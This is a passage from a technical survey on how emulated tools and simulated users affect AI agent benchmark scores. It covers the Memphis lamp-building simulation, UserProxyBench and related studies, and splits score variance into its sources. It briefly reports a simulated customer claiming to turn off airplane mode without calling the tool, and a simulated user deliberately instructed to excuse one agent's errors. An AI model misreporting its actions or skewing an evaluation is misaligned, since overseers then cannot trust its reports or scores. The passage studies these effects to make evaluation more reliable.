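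To find a contradiction, a checker needs the earlier calls as well as the current one. *Qwen-AgentWorld* tests emulators on pairs of calls in which the first writes something and the second reads it. A program then checks the result, for instance that a file contains what the agent wrote to it. An evaluator could run the same check during an agent test, but the check would miss incorrect information that no later call reads.

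### Memphis: building lamps in a simulated city

*Memphis* (Ahmed and Khalil, 2026) relies mostly on checks after the run. In October 2026, Ahmed and Khalil had OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol manage two human workers in Cairo over chat. The model had 7,000 Egyptian pounds and five shifts to produce as many USB desk lamps as possible, and it produced two. Ahmed and Khalil then used the chats to simulate the first two shifts. The agent under test takes over as manager, and its score is the number of acceptable lamps delivered by the deadline.

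The emulator is another instance of GPT-6.1 Sol, which plays the workers, the shops and the rest of the city. It receives a file of facts that the real workers observed, such as one shop's stock of five phone stands. Software draws plausible values for things they did not see, such as the stock of other shops, and fixes them before the trial. Ordinary code tracks the time and the budget. It also decides at random when a worker makes a mistake, because the emulator produced only minor mistakes on its own.

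The facts file is meant to reduce emulator noise. In one early trial, 14 finished lamps went undelivered because the emulator treated the client's address as impossible to find without internet access. In another, the workers found it easily. Ahmed and Khalil fixed this by adding to the file that the address is on an ordinary street next to a named mall.

In the final version, GPT-6.1 Sol delivered an average of 1.0 lamps per trial. With a one-page hint about where to buy parts and who could wire them, it delivered 9.2.

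### Four grades of fairness

After each trial, an instance of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 audits the run. It reads the input and output of every emulator call, the emulator's notes and the agent's transcript, and looks for any point at which the emulator or the judge changed what happened. For each error, it estimates the probability that the number of lamps changed. A bad decision by the agent does not count as an error, and neither does variation that a real person would also show. The trial then gets one of four grades:

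| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Fair | Nothing outside the agent's control changed the number of lamps |
| Mostly fair | One possible error, but it is unlikely to have changed the number |
| Partly fair | An error plausibly changed the number |
| Not fair | An error probably changed the number |

"Fair" here means consistent with the facts file and, where the file leaves the outcome open, with the rate of setbacks in the real attempt. Ahmed and Khalil ran the task in numbered rounds and reported three audited rounds with GPT-6.1 Sol as the agent. Each of these had ten trials, five with the hint and five without.

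| Round | Fair | Mostly fair | Partly fair | Not fair | Lamps with hint | Lamps without hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 10.2 | 1.8 |
| 16 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 11.2 | 2.4 |
| 18 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 9.2 | 1.0 |

They do not list the repairs round by round. In one known change after round 13, they removed a threshold that had led the judge to reject eight lamps in one trial. The audits generally found missing facts and loose wording, and they wrote each repair as a rule for every trial. The rise from three fair trials to seven suggests that the repairs helped, but with ten trials per round it could be chance. All the rounds also used the same five sets of random facts, so the repairs may work less well on new ones.

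Round 18 was the first to meet the conditions for ending development, even though its grades were the same as round 16's. The conditions were that no error had probably changed a result, that each trial's count was within one lamp of the range the audit considered fair, and that the counts the audits expected were within half a lamp of the actual counts on average.

The one partly fair trial in round 18 is an example of what the audits check for. According to the facts file, a technician had a certain daily capacity and would keep finished work for collection. But the simulated technician refused three times to commit to another batch, and the agent then dropped a planned search for more lamp stands. The audit estimated a roughly 45% chance that this reduced the count.

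A human reviewer who checked four of the audits called that 45% speculative, because the extra lamps would still have needed stands, assembly and testing. The reviewer agreed with three of the four grades. The audits were right in all 12 findings about inconsistencies or technical faults, but in only one of six claims that the simulation had been too easy. The audits may therefore be better at finding contradictions in the record than at judging realism, though the sample is small.

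The grades can also contradict the audit's own estimates. In a later round with Claude Opus 5.5 as the agent, one audit gave a 60% chance that an error had caused the loss of a lamp, yet graded the trial mostly fair, although by the definitions it was not fair. Calculating the grade from the stated probability would prevent this.

### An error no audit could flag

Auditing a run against the facts file doesn't show whether the file describes Cairo correctly, so Ahmed and Khalil also compared how often setbacks occurred in the simulation and in the real attempt. The table shows five of the eight kinds of setback, and some of the real counts are approximate.

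| Setback | Real attempt | Simulation, round 18 |
|---|---|---|
| First request for an item fails | 12 of 19 (63%) | 289 of 348 (83%) |
| Long car ride takes longer than estimated | 4 of 6 (67%) | 44 of 44 (100%) |
| Technician or shop misses a promised wiring time | 3 of 5 (60%) | 6 of 26 (23%) |
| Claim about a product is wrong | 4 of 9 (44%) | 10 of 38 (26%) |
| Worker's photo needs a retake or follow-up question | 9 of 53 (17%) | 47 of 330 (14%) |

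The 90% intervals of the real and simulated rates overlap for six of the eight kinds. They don't overlap in the first two rows, where the simulation was harsher. Overlap is weak evidence of a match when the real rate is based on a few cases. For example, the intervals for missed wiring times overlap even though the rates are 60% and 23%.

A closer look revealed a mistake, as all six missed times came from a shop that offered to do the wiring and then withdrew the offer. The technicians who did the wiring kept all 20 of their promises, because the only technician the facts file described as ever being late was on the other side of the city. Every technician behaved as the facts file described, so the audits had nothing to flag.

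The mistake favours plans that depend on technicians, including the plan in the hint. Ahmed and Khalil replayed the hinted trials with delays at the real rate. Delays of 30 to 60 minutes would mean about 0.04 fewer lamps per trial, since the agents had usually ordered the wiring days in advance. If technicians were about two hours late on the day of collection, the average of 9.2 lamps would fall by 1.2 to 2.3. Both estimates are probably too low, because they ignore lamps beyond the ninth.

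Ahmed and Khalil also derived a limit on how far emulator errors can shift an agent's average score:

|real score − simulated score| ≤ highest possible score × sum of the expected errors at each step

The error at a step is the largest difference between any event's probability in the real world and its probability in the simulated one. It can come from a departure from the facts file, which an audit can detect, or from a rate estimated from too few cases, which comparison with real records can reveal. It can also come from a situation that the real workers never encountered, and none of the checks measures error from that source.

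The limit is too loose to guarantee anything about a particular score. Each trial took at least 137 emulator calls, and if each call had an error of 1%, the limit would exceed the highest possible score. But it shows that which errors matter depends on which parts of the environment the agent reaches. Claude Opus 5.5's trials more often involved businesses that the real workers had never dealt with, so its score probably depends more on invented facts than GPT-6.1 Sol's does.

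### Which check catches which error

| Error | Example | What can catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed output | "Eighty-four dollars" where the software expects a number | Code that checks the format before delivery |
| Contradiction | A bill is still listed as unpaid after a successful payment | Code that compares the response with stored state, or a model that reads the earlier calls |
| Plausible falsehood that conflicts with a known rule or fact | A technician refuses work that the facts file allows | A model that compares the response with the tool's documentation, code or facts |
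| Plausible falsehood that conflicts with nothing on record | A technician is never late | Comparison with the real tool or with real records |

Only the first kind is easy to catch reliably. When models in EnvSimBench rejected a valid latitude of 38.75, they returned an ordinary error message that a format check would accept. Liu and colleagues say such errors occur because models invent plausible rules based on real-world conventions instead of following the tool's code. A checker that doesn't have the code could make the same mistake.

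### What to do with faulty runs

Discarding runs that emulator errors changed can bias a comparison between agents, because some agents trigger more errors than others.

Suppose a quick agent and a careful agent each attempt 50 easy tasks and 50 hard ones. With reliable tools, both would solve 90% of the easy tasks and 30% of the hard ones, for a score of 60%. Emulator errors ruin only hard runs, regardless of whether the agent would have succeeded. They ruin 10 of the quick agent's runs and 30 of the careful agent's, because the careful agent makes more calls.

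| | Quick agent | Careful agent |
|---|---|---|
| Score with reliable tools | 60% | 60% |
| Score with all runs included | 57% | 51% |
| Score with ruined runs discarded | 63% | 73% |

The careful agent scores six points lower than the other agent when the ruined runs are included, and almost ten points higher when they are discarded, because discarding them removes most of its hard tasks. The two agents are equally good, so an evaluator who reported only one of these results would show a difference that doesn't exist. Reporting both, along with the number of runs discarded for each agent, shows that the ranking depends on how the evaluator treats the errors.

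Statisticians call this conditioning on a post-treatment variable, meaning one that the thing under study can affect. Here the choice of agent affects whether a run contains an error. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains that comparing only cases with the same value of such a variable generally does not give a causal effect. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) gives the example of estimating education's effect on wages from employed people only, when education also affects who has a job.

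The audits of Memphis show, on a small scale, how the fairness of trials can affect a comparison between models. With the hint, GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 9.2 lamps in round 18 and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 4.6 over its three rounds. Counting only the trials graded fair changes the averages to 8.7 and 5.1 and reduces the gap from 4.6 lamps to 3.6, partly because GPT-6.1 Sol's best trial, with 13 lamps, was graded mostly fair. Ahmed and Khalil kept such trials in their results and reran only those that failed for technical reasons.

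Repeating a faulty run on the same task keeps the mix of tasks equal, and in the example above it would restore both scores to 60%. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon et al., 2026) does this in a test of voice agents, where 12.0% of trials needed a rerun because the simulated caller had made a mistake, most often by hanging up too early. Some bias can remain if errors are more likely in runs that are already going badly. If a simulated caller tends to hang up on slow agents, for instance, reruns give those agents another chance at the conversations they were handling worst.

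Evaluators can also count every faulty run as a failure. *VAmoS Bench* (2026), another test of voice agents, did this with 57 of 3,300 calls, 55 of which never connected. This prevents an agent's score from rising because faulty runs were excluded, but the agent may lose points for a fault in the test.

Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues (2026), in *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents*, reported how much their rule for excluding runs with simulator errors affected the results. The businesses in their test run on code, but a simulated user answers the agent's questions, and an audit of 1,910 exchanges found 11% of this user's decisions wrong. They excluded a run only if the mistake could have changed a criterion that the agent failed. This rule excluded between one and ten of each system's 882 runs. Because it removes only failures, it can raise a score but not lower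 it. Without any exclusions, no system's completion or trust rate changed by more than 0.8 points. When they excluded every run with any mistake by the simulated user, no rate changed by more than two points. The ranking stayed the same under all three rules.

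## Simulated users: changing the simulator while the agent stays fixed

A simulated user, like an emulated tool, is a language model that writes part of what the agent reads. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) therefore treats the simulated user as part of the measuring apparatus rather than a fixed part of the benchmark. Few experiments with emulated tools change only the emulating model. The comparison of MirrorAPI with GPT-4o did, whereas Lu and colleagues also changed the judge. Several experiments with simulated users change only the user. In most of them, the tools are ordinary code and a program scores the result, so a change in the score comes from either the user or chance.

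Simulated users are an imperfect analogy for emulated tools. Some of the difference between two simulated users is legitimate variation, which should not exist between two emulations of the same tool. A customer asked for an order number can give it or claim to have lost it, and both may be in character, but a bank's database has one correct answer to a balance request. A simulated user also has an easier job in one respect, because it reads its facts from a script and rarely has to work out what a tool call changed. The size of an effect found with simulated users therefore does not carry over to emulated tools, although the effect often arises in the same way.

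### One agent and seven simulated customers

In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) ran GPT-5.5 as the agent on 375 customer-service tasks from the τ²-bench family and changed only the model that played the customer. Each customer has a private script with a goal, the facts they know and some standing rules, such as waiting for the agent to ask before giving information. The reward is 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 otherwise. The last column gives the User Fidelity Score, the share of runs in which the customer broke no rules.

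| Simulated customer | Telecom | Airline | Retail | Banking | Mean reward | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.965 | 0.880 | 0.886 | 0.454 | 0.796 | 0.864 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.947 | 0.880 | 0.851 | 0.458 | 0.784 | 0.778 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.895 | 0.920 | 0.860 | 0.443 | 0.779 | 0.612 |
| Gemma 31B | 0.912 | 0.840 | 0.763 | 0.433 | 0.737 | 0.845 |
| Gemma 26B | 0.833 | 0.880 | 0.728 | 0.438 | 0.720 | 0.759 |
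| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.947 | 0.800 | 0.719 | 0.412 | 0.720 | 0.752 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.895 | 0.640 | 0.588 | 0.454 | 0.644 | 0.599 |

The same agent's mean reward ranges from 0.644 to 0.796 depending on which model simulates the customer. The gap is almost 30 points in retail but under five in banking, where the agent fails more than half the tasks with every simulator.

Each model played each customer only once, at a temperature of 1.0. The overall gap of 15.2 points is still too large to be chance, since its standard error is about three points. Without GPT-5.4 mini, however, the gap halves to 7.6 points, and chance alone could typically spread six equivalent models over as much as five. Chance is also a concern in *Not Every User Says It All* (2026), which compared a small and a large simulated user on 34 retail tasks. The differences were no larger than the standard deviations between repeated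 rounds, which ran from 2.9 to 9.5 points.

To score fidelity, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote four to eight rules per task, each tied to a passage in the script or guidelines. GPT-5.6 Sol checked the rules, and Claude Opus 4.8 then graded the conversations without being told which model had played the customer. A run fails if the customer breaks any rule. Tasks have 5.7 rules on average, so a customer that followed each rule 95% of the time would score about 0.75 if the errors were independent.

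Jain and Sandhu suggest using the cheapest model that reaches a required fidelity. At a threshold of 0.84, that is Gemma 31B, which costs about 1.75 cents per run, compared with 5.6 cents for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The two differ by only two points in fidelity, but the agent scores six points lower with Gemma, and 12 points lower in retail. So two evaluators could both meet the threshold and publish clearly different scores for the same agent.

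### Why the reward misses the most common error

The most common error was premature disclosure, with 480 failures, compared with 134 for departing from the goal. In one telecom run, for example, the customer opened the conversation with a name and phone number the agent had not asked for.

The reward depends mainly on the final state of the databases. An agent that receives a phone number unasked can reach the same final state as one that had to ask, so both earn a 1. Runs with premature disclosure had a pass rate only 4.3 points lower on average than runs without it, and the median difference was 3.3 points in favor of the runs with disclosure. When the customer departed from its goal, for instance by stopping early, the pass rate was 51.5 points lower.

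Premature disclosure does reduce the agent's work. In successful runs with this error, the agent made 1.06 fewer tool calls and asked 0.26 fewer questions. The runs compared may differ in other ways, but the direction was the same for all seven simulated customers. Overall, 24.4% of successful runs contained at least one broken rule. The agent earned the same telecom reward, 0.947, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 mini as the customer, although Sonnet kept to its script in 47% of runs and GPT-4.1 mini in 74%.

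The small effect on the reward may also be specific to GPT-5.5, which might have asked for the information anyway. A weaker agent might forget to ask for a phone number in 30% of tasks and fail them. If the customer volunteers the number in half of those tasks, that agent's score rises from 70% to 85%, while an agent that always asks stays at 100%, so the measured gap between them shrinks from 30 percentage points to 15. Jain and Sandhu tested only one agent, so their results do not rule this out.

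An emulated tool makes the same kind of error when it returns more than the real tool would. StableToolBench instructs its emulator to supply "rich information", so its answer to a balance request might include unpaid bills that a careless agent would not have looked up.

The fidelity score also misses some errors. Telecom customers have their own tools, such as a switch for airplane mode, so a program can check whether they used them. The customers omitted a required action in 54 of 658 runs, and 23 of those 54 had passed every rule.

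### A smaller spread in AppWorld-UL

Chen, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller effect in *AppWorld-UL*. They added a simulated user to AppWorld's apps and wrote 516 tasks with missing details that only the user can supply, such as which of two workout notes to attach to an email. They ran GPT-5.5 as the agent with three models as the user. The agent both asked every necessary question and passed all the tests on 39.2% of tasks with GPT-4.1 as the user, 44.5% with GPT-5 and 41.8% with GPT-5.5.

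These results have a standard deviation of 2.2 points, compared with 4.9 for the seven customers in UserProxyBench, calculated with the same formula. A single score of 42% on 516 tasks has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the choice of user model may have made no difference.

The simulated user strongly affects the agent's results in this benchmark. The agent completed 12.8% of the tasks when the user refused to reveal anything, and 78.1% when the agent had all the user's information from the start.

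A more likely reason for the small spread is that the user model has little to decide. It has a short list of questions and answers, often just one pair. When the agent asks a question, the model checks whether it matches one on the list and, if so, gives the stored answer in its own words. If nothing matches, it deflects, for example by telling the agent to decide. The simulated customer in τ²-bench, by contrast, has to carry on a whole conversation from a prose script and decide when to reveal each fact and when to stop.

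The narrower role also seems to produce fewer errors. Chen and colleagues reviewed 312 of the simulated user's responses and judged four wrong (1.3%). In UserProxyBench, 14% to 40% of runs contained a broken rule, depending on the model. The gap is wide, although the first rate is per response, the second is per run, and the two studies used different standards for errors.

The choice of models explains some of the remaining difference. Chen and colleagues compared three full-size OpenAI models, while Jain and Sandhu included several small ones. Without GPT-5.4 mini, the standard deviation in UserProxyBench falls from 4.9 to 3.1 points, not far above the 2.2 in AppWorld-UL. But even a small spread can matter on a leaderboard. Chen and colleagues' three results span 5.3 points, while GPT-5.5 leads GLM 5.1 by only 2.9 points in their main results.

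### Which user errors change a score

For *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), two annotators read each of 200 conversations in which GPT-4.1 played both the agent and the customer. They called a customer's error critical if it made the task impossible, such as a request that contradicted the customer's goal, and benign otherwise.

| Domain | Conversations | Any user error | Critical user error |
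|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100 | 47% | 13% |
| Retail | 50 | 40% | 12% |
| Telecom | 50 | 16% | 6% |

If critical errors are equally likely whether or not the agent would have succeeded, then

measured score = score without critical errors × (1 − share of runs with a critical error)

An agent that would complete 80% of the retail tasks therefore scores about 70%, and a perfect agent scores 88%. Another 28% of retail conversations contain benign errors, which do not block the task but can raise a score if they make the task easier, as premature disclosure may.

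Barres and colleagues attribute the lower error rates in telecom to the customer's tools. A telecom customer has a simulated phone and can look up its signal strength instead of inventing it. With 50 conversations in each domain, the drop in the overall error rate from 40% in retail to 16% in telecom is unlikely to be due to chance, but the drop in critical errors from 12% to 6% could be.

The spread of rewards in UserProxyBench fits this explanation. It was 13 points in telecom, compared with 28 in airline and 30 in retail. But telecom rewards were also close to the maximum, which left less room to vary. Tools also constrain a simulated customer only if it uses them. In one successful run, Gemma 26B claimed to be turning off airplane mode but never called the tool, and the phone stayed in airplane mode.

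### Whether agents keep their order

*SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) ran five coding agents on 75 tasks with each of two simulated users, which reveal their requirements gradually. It then scored the code using the original benchmarks' tests and grading rules.

| Agent | Solved with Opus 4.7 as user | Solved with GPT-5.5 as user |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 25.3% | 24.0% |
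| Opus 4.8 | 22.7% | 30.7% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 20.0% | 17.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14.7% | 20.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 14.7% | 14.7% |

The top two agents swap places, but Opus 4.8's gain of eight points is barely larger than its standard error of about seven. With most agents, the GPT-5.5 user sent nearly twice as many messages as the Opus 4.7 user, and it inspected the agent's files far more often. About 12% of the causes that Raghavendra and colleagues assigned to failed runs were requirements that the user had never mentioned, which no agent could be expected to meet.

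In other experiments, the ranking of agents was more stable. *MIMESIS* (2026) compared agents trained in different ways under nine user models, none of which had been used in the training. Each of two successive improvements to the training raised the average score under all nine. In *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026), three user models each worked with four assistants that offered unrequested help. All three accepted Claude 4.5 Sonnet's proposals most often, but the acceptance rate depended heavily on the simulator. It was 49.5% with Claude as the user and about 80% with the other two.

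### Simulators that agree with each other but not with people

Several simulators can give similar scores and all be wrong in the same direction. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. They gave the same role to 31 language models, with GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks when people played the customer, and did better with most of the general-purpose models, up to 77.8%.

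The models were easier to serve than people, because they gave more information at once and complained less when something went wrong. GPT-4o used a polite expression in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people, and only 1% of its messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29%. Many of the models gave a higher score than people did. Zhou, Sun and colleagues conclude that agreement across simulators makes it less likely that a result depends on one model, but cannot replace a check with people.

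Some of the gap may come from the scoring. The reward requires an exact match with the expected database, and participants judged about 71% of the zero-reward conversations to be successful. Participants were also playing a role instead of pursuing a need of their own.

Close averages can also hide disagreement. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's retail tasks, and its success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9% across four models playing the customer. To compare simulated customers with people, the researchers chose 18 tasks on which the agent had succeeded in 50% of simulated runs overall. With participants in the United States, it succeeded in 45.2% of runs, about five points less. But when the researchers compared tasks of similar difficulty, the simulated and human rates differed by 15.1 points on average.

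On tasks where the agent had failed all five simulated runs, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with human users. Selection explains part of this gap, because a task with a true success rate of 20% has about a one-in-three chance of five straight failures. On tasks where the agent had succeeded in 60% of simulated runs, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with human users, and selection explains much less of that gap.

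A simulator also has no single human score to match, because the agent's success rate differs between groups of speakers. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. In matched samples of 45 failed conversations each, people caused 62.2% of the failures and simulated customers caused 40.0%. A simulated customer that never makes a mistake is therefore unrealistic, as is an emulated API that never times out.

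Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, tested whether simulators rank agents as real users do. They replayed 351 real sessions with six simulators and ranked nine agents by the users' reactions. The best simulator's ranking had a Kendall's τ of 0.67 with the real users' ranking, where 1 means the same order. If there were no ties, it put six of the 36 pairs of agents in the wrong order. The simulator based on Claude Sonnet 5 put ten pairs in the wrong order (τ = 0.44), although its overall pattern of behaviour was the closest to that of real users.

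They also instructed a simulated user to favour one agent by excusing its errors and praising imperfect work. This bias changed the agents' scores and ranks, but four existing sets of measures for judging simulators failed to detect it. The new measure, which compares rankings directly, detected it, although the same team designed both the bias and the measure.

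## How much score variance comes from the environment

Changing the simulated customer in UserProxyBench changed the same agent's score by up to 15 points, and agents in the MirrorAPI experiment scored lower when GPT-4o emulated their tools. The environment can clearly affect scores, but neither result measures how much of the variance in a typical score comes from it. Estimating that share requires a list of everything else that can change a score and enough repeated runs to separate the effects.

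### The parts of a score

Suppose an agent attempts one task with one emulator, and a judge marks the result. The score is then a sum of parts:

score = overall average + task + agent + emulator + interactions + agent sampling + emulator noise + judge

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Task | Paying a bill is easier than disputing one |
| Agent | One agent solves more tasks than another with every emulator |
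| Emulator | One emulator rejects more valid calls, whichever agent makes them |
| Interaction | Those rejections cost a careful agent more, because it makes more calls |
| Agent sampling | After identical responses, the agent pays in one run and asks the user in the next |
| Emulator noise | For an identical call and state, the emulator accepts a payment in one run and rejects it in the next |
| Judge | The judge passes a trajectory the first time and fails it the second |

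If the parts are independent, their variances add up to the variance of the score. Each of these is a variance component.

When all agents attempt the same tasks with the same emulator, the task and emulator effects cancel out of a comparison between two agents. The interaction between agent and emulator remains, because it is the difference in bias, b_A − b_B.

### Crossing agents with emulators

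Suppose a crossed design pairs *a* agents with *m* emulators, and the evaluator runs each pairing *r* times. The components then come from three comparisons:

1. The spread of repeated runs around the average of their own pairing gives the run variance. This covers agent sampling, emulator noise and the judge.
2. Some pairings score higher or lower than the agent's average and the emulator's average would predict. The spread of these deviations, *d*², contains the interaction, plus whatever run variance is left after averaging *r* runs.
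3. The spread of the emulators' averages contains the emulator effect, plus a chance contribution from *d*².

Subtracting the chance contributions gives the estimates:

interaction variance = d² − run variance / r

emulator variance = variance of the emulator averages − d² / a

agent variance = variance of the agent averages − d² / m

Without the subtraction, even identical emulators would seem to differ, because averages of a few runs vary by chance. If each pairing runs only once, there is no spread to use in the first comparison. The interaction and the run variance then can't be separated, and *d*², which statisticians call the residual, contains both.

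### Four emulator settings in StableToolBench

Guo and colleagues tested whether a change in GPT-4 Turbo would affect StableToolBench's scores. They ran eight agents with two versions of the model as the emulator, each version at temperatures of 1 and 0.1. The design was crossed, with one run per pairing, but they did not calculate variance components from it. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

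| Agent | Older version, 1 | Older version, 0.1 | Newer version, 1 | Newer version, 0.1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (June 2023), chain of thought | 49.1 | 49.0 | 52.1 | 50.2 | 50.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (June 2023), depth-first search | 68.1 | 67.4 | 69.3 | 67.9 | 68.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023), chain of thought | 55.4 | 56.3 | 57.7 | 54.5 | 56.0 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023), depth-first search | 69.7 | 70.3 | 71.4 | 70.4 | 70.5 |
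| GPT-3.5 Turbo (November 2023), chain of thought | 52.1 | 51.1 | 54.5 | 52.7 | 52.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (November 2023), depth-first search | 69.9 | 71.2 | 70.0 | 71.0 | 70.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, chain of thought | 60.8 | 62.4 | 63.6 | 64.0 | 62.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, depth-first search | 73.2 | 76.2 | 75.0 | 77.3 | 75.4 |
| Average | 62.3 | 63.0 | 64.2 | 63.5 | 63.2 |

The residual variance is 1.07. The averages for the four settings have a variance of 0.65. Chance accounts for 1.07 / 8 = 0.13 of that, so the emulator component is 0.52. The same calculation gives an agent component of 88.1 − 1.07 / 4 = 87.9.

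| Component | Variance | Standard deviation (points) | Share of total | Share within an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 87.9 | 9.4 | 98.2% | |
| Emulator setting | 0.52 | 0.7 | 0.6% | 33% |
| Residual | 1.07 | 1.0 | 1.2% | 67% |

Both emulator shares are correct, but they apply to different comparisons. The setting hardly matters for distinguishing an agent that scores 50% from one that scores 75%. When one agent's score changes between two settings, though, the setting accounts for about a third of the variance.

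Guo and colleagues concluded that the changes were within the variance of the evaluation, which is reasonable for any one agent. But seven of the eight agents scored higher with the newer version, and the average rose by 1.2 points. Differences between settings this large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time.

The estimate of one third is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 90%, because it comes from only four settings. All four use the same model family, so they are weak evidence about emulators from other companies. If the server used its cache as it did in the main runs, the emulator also answered only a small share of the calls. An emulator that wrote every response could have a larger effect.

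### What the residual contains

The 0.52 measures differences between settings. Emulator noise, the variation in an emulator's answers from run to run at the same setting, is part of the residual, along with variation from agent sampling, the interaction and the judge.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of only the judge's part of the variance. The plus-or-minus values imply a variance of about 0.8 for one judging pass. Averaging three passes reduces this to 0.26, or a quarter of the residual. The true figure is probably lower, because the plus-or-minus values on StableToolBench's average scores seem to overstate the judge's variation.

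The effect of the emulator's temperature may also depend on the agent. Lowering the temperature left the overall average at 63.2 but changed individual agents' scores by between −1.4 and +2.7 points. The two GPT-4 Turbo agents gained, while five of the other six lost. GPT-4 Turbo was also the emulator, so an emulator may suit agents built on the same model. The evidence for this interaction is weak, because the p-value is about 0.02 and it is the largest of the three interactions testable with this design.

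The environment accounts for a larger share of the score variance when the agents are similar. Three of the depth-first agents averaged between 68.2 and 70.5, so the agent variance among them is about 1.5, compared with 87.9 among all eight agents. If the emulator and residual variances stayed the same, the environment would account for 17% of the total variance among these three, compared with 0.6% among all eight. People often use leaderboards to choose between agents whose scores are this close.

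Running both agents with the same setting reduces the noise in their comparison only slightly, because the residual variance remains. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √(2 × 1.07) = 1.5 points with the same setting and √(2 × 1.59) = 1.8 points with different settings.

### Branching a run at one tool call

To separate emulator noise from agent sampling, an evaluator can stop a run just after the agent makes a tool call and save the conversation and the state. The emulator then answers that same call several times, and the agent continues several times from each answer. The variance of the outcome splits exactly into two parts:

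variance of outcome = variance of the success rates after each response + average variance that remains after a response

The first part comes from the emulator's answer to this call. The second comes from everything later, including the agent's own sampling.

Suppose the agent checks its balance before paying the electricity bill. The emulator returns the correct balance of 500 dollars in 80% of runs and an incorrect balance of 50 dollars in the other 20%. The agent pays successfully 90% of the time after seeing the correct balance and 20% of the time after seeing the incorrect one, so its overall success rate is 76%.

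| Source | Calculation | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| The emulator's answer | 0.8 × 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.2)² | 0.078 |
| Everything after it | 0.8 × 0.09 + 0.2 × 0.16 | 0.104 |
| Total | 0.76 × 0.24 | 0.182 |

This one response accounts for 43% of the variance in the outcome from that point on.

A real test would estimate the success rates from a limited number of continuations. With ten continuations per response, chance would add about 0.104 / 10 = 0.010 to the variance of the measured rates, which the evaluator has to subtract. With only one continuation per response, the evaluator cannot separate the two parts of the variance.

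Branching a run at one call measures the emulator's effect at that call only. To estimate its effect over whole runs, an evaluator can pick one call at random from each of many runs, measure the score variance that the emulator's response to that call contributes, and multiply it by the number of calls in that run. The average of these products estimates the variance that all the emulator's responses contribute together. The calls must be chosen at random, because branching only at suspicious responses would exaggerate the emulator's share.

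### Why the split depends on the path

An emulator can affect only the calls an agent makes, so its contribution to score variance depends on what the agent did earlier. Suppose an agent pays immediately in half of its runs, which always works, and checks its balance first in the other half. When the agent checks, the emulator gives a wrong balance 20% of the time, which makes the agent fail. The agent succeeds in 90% of runs overall, so the variance of its pass/fail score is 0.09.

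A branch test follows the order of events, so the agent's choice comes first. The expected success rate is either 100% or 80% depending on that choice, which contributes a variance of 0.01. The emulator's response contributes the remaining 0.08, or 89% of the total.

Now suppose the evaluator uses fixed seeds, so that whether the emulator would give a wrong balance is settled before the run starts. A crossed design of agent seeds and emulator seeds would divide the same 0.09 differently:

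| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's choice alone | 0.01 | 11% |
| Emulator's answer alone | 0.04 | 44% |
| Interaction | 0.04 | 44% |

The emulator's share is therefore 44% or 89%, depending on whether it includes the interaction. Both figures are valid, since a failure requires both a balance check and a wrong answer. An evaluator who publishes a single percentage should say which method produced it.

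Agents' runs diverge early even when their tools always give the same output for the same input. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, had six models attempt 19 tasks ten times each with simulated tools of this kind. When two runs differed, 60% of the first differences came within the first two steps. This figure is the share of first differences, not of all behavioural variance as Yagubyan describes it, and an early difference need not affect the result.

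The agents were more consistent in their choice of tools than in their arguments, with average similarity scores of 0.87 and 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1. Differences in the arguments had no clear relationship with success. They might matter more with an emulator, because a harmless rewording can cause a cache miss. Variation in the agent then leads to variation in the environment.

### Run-to-run spread on other benchmarks

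Bjarnason and colleagues ran agents on SWE-bench Verified, which uses real tools instead of emulated ones, and their scores had standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.8 points. The best and worst of ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the agent and the temperature. Automated tests scored the results, so no judge model added to the spread, but the experiment did not separate the agent's sampling from variation in the environment, such as timing.

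StableToolBench's score averages six groups of unequal size, which makes it roughly as noisy as a plain average over 680 tasks. Its residual of 1.0 points would be about 1.2 on a benchmark with 500 tasks, like SWE-bench Verified. Scores of agents with real tools vary about that much, so the residual is not evidence of large emulator noise. It doesn't rule out large emulator noise either, because the agents' own variation may be smaller on StableToolBench's shorter tasks.

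Results on individual tasks vary much more than the average score across tasks. DeepSWE-preview, one of the SWE-bench agents, solved 34.4% of tasks on average when run with the R2E-Gym software. In five attempts, it would solve 52.9% of the tasks at least once but only 15.5% all five times. Most of this variation cancels out over 500 tasks, so the environment's share of the variance can differ greatly between one task and a whole benchmark.

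### Repeating the judge and changing the judge

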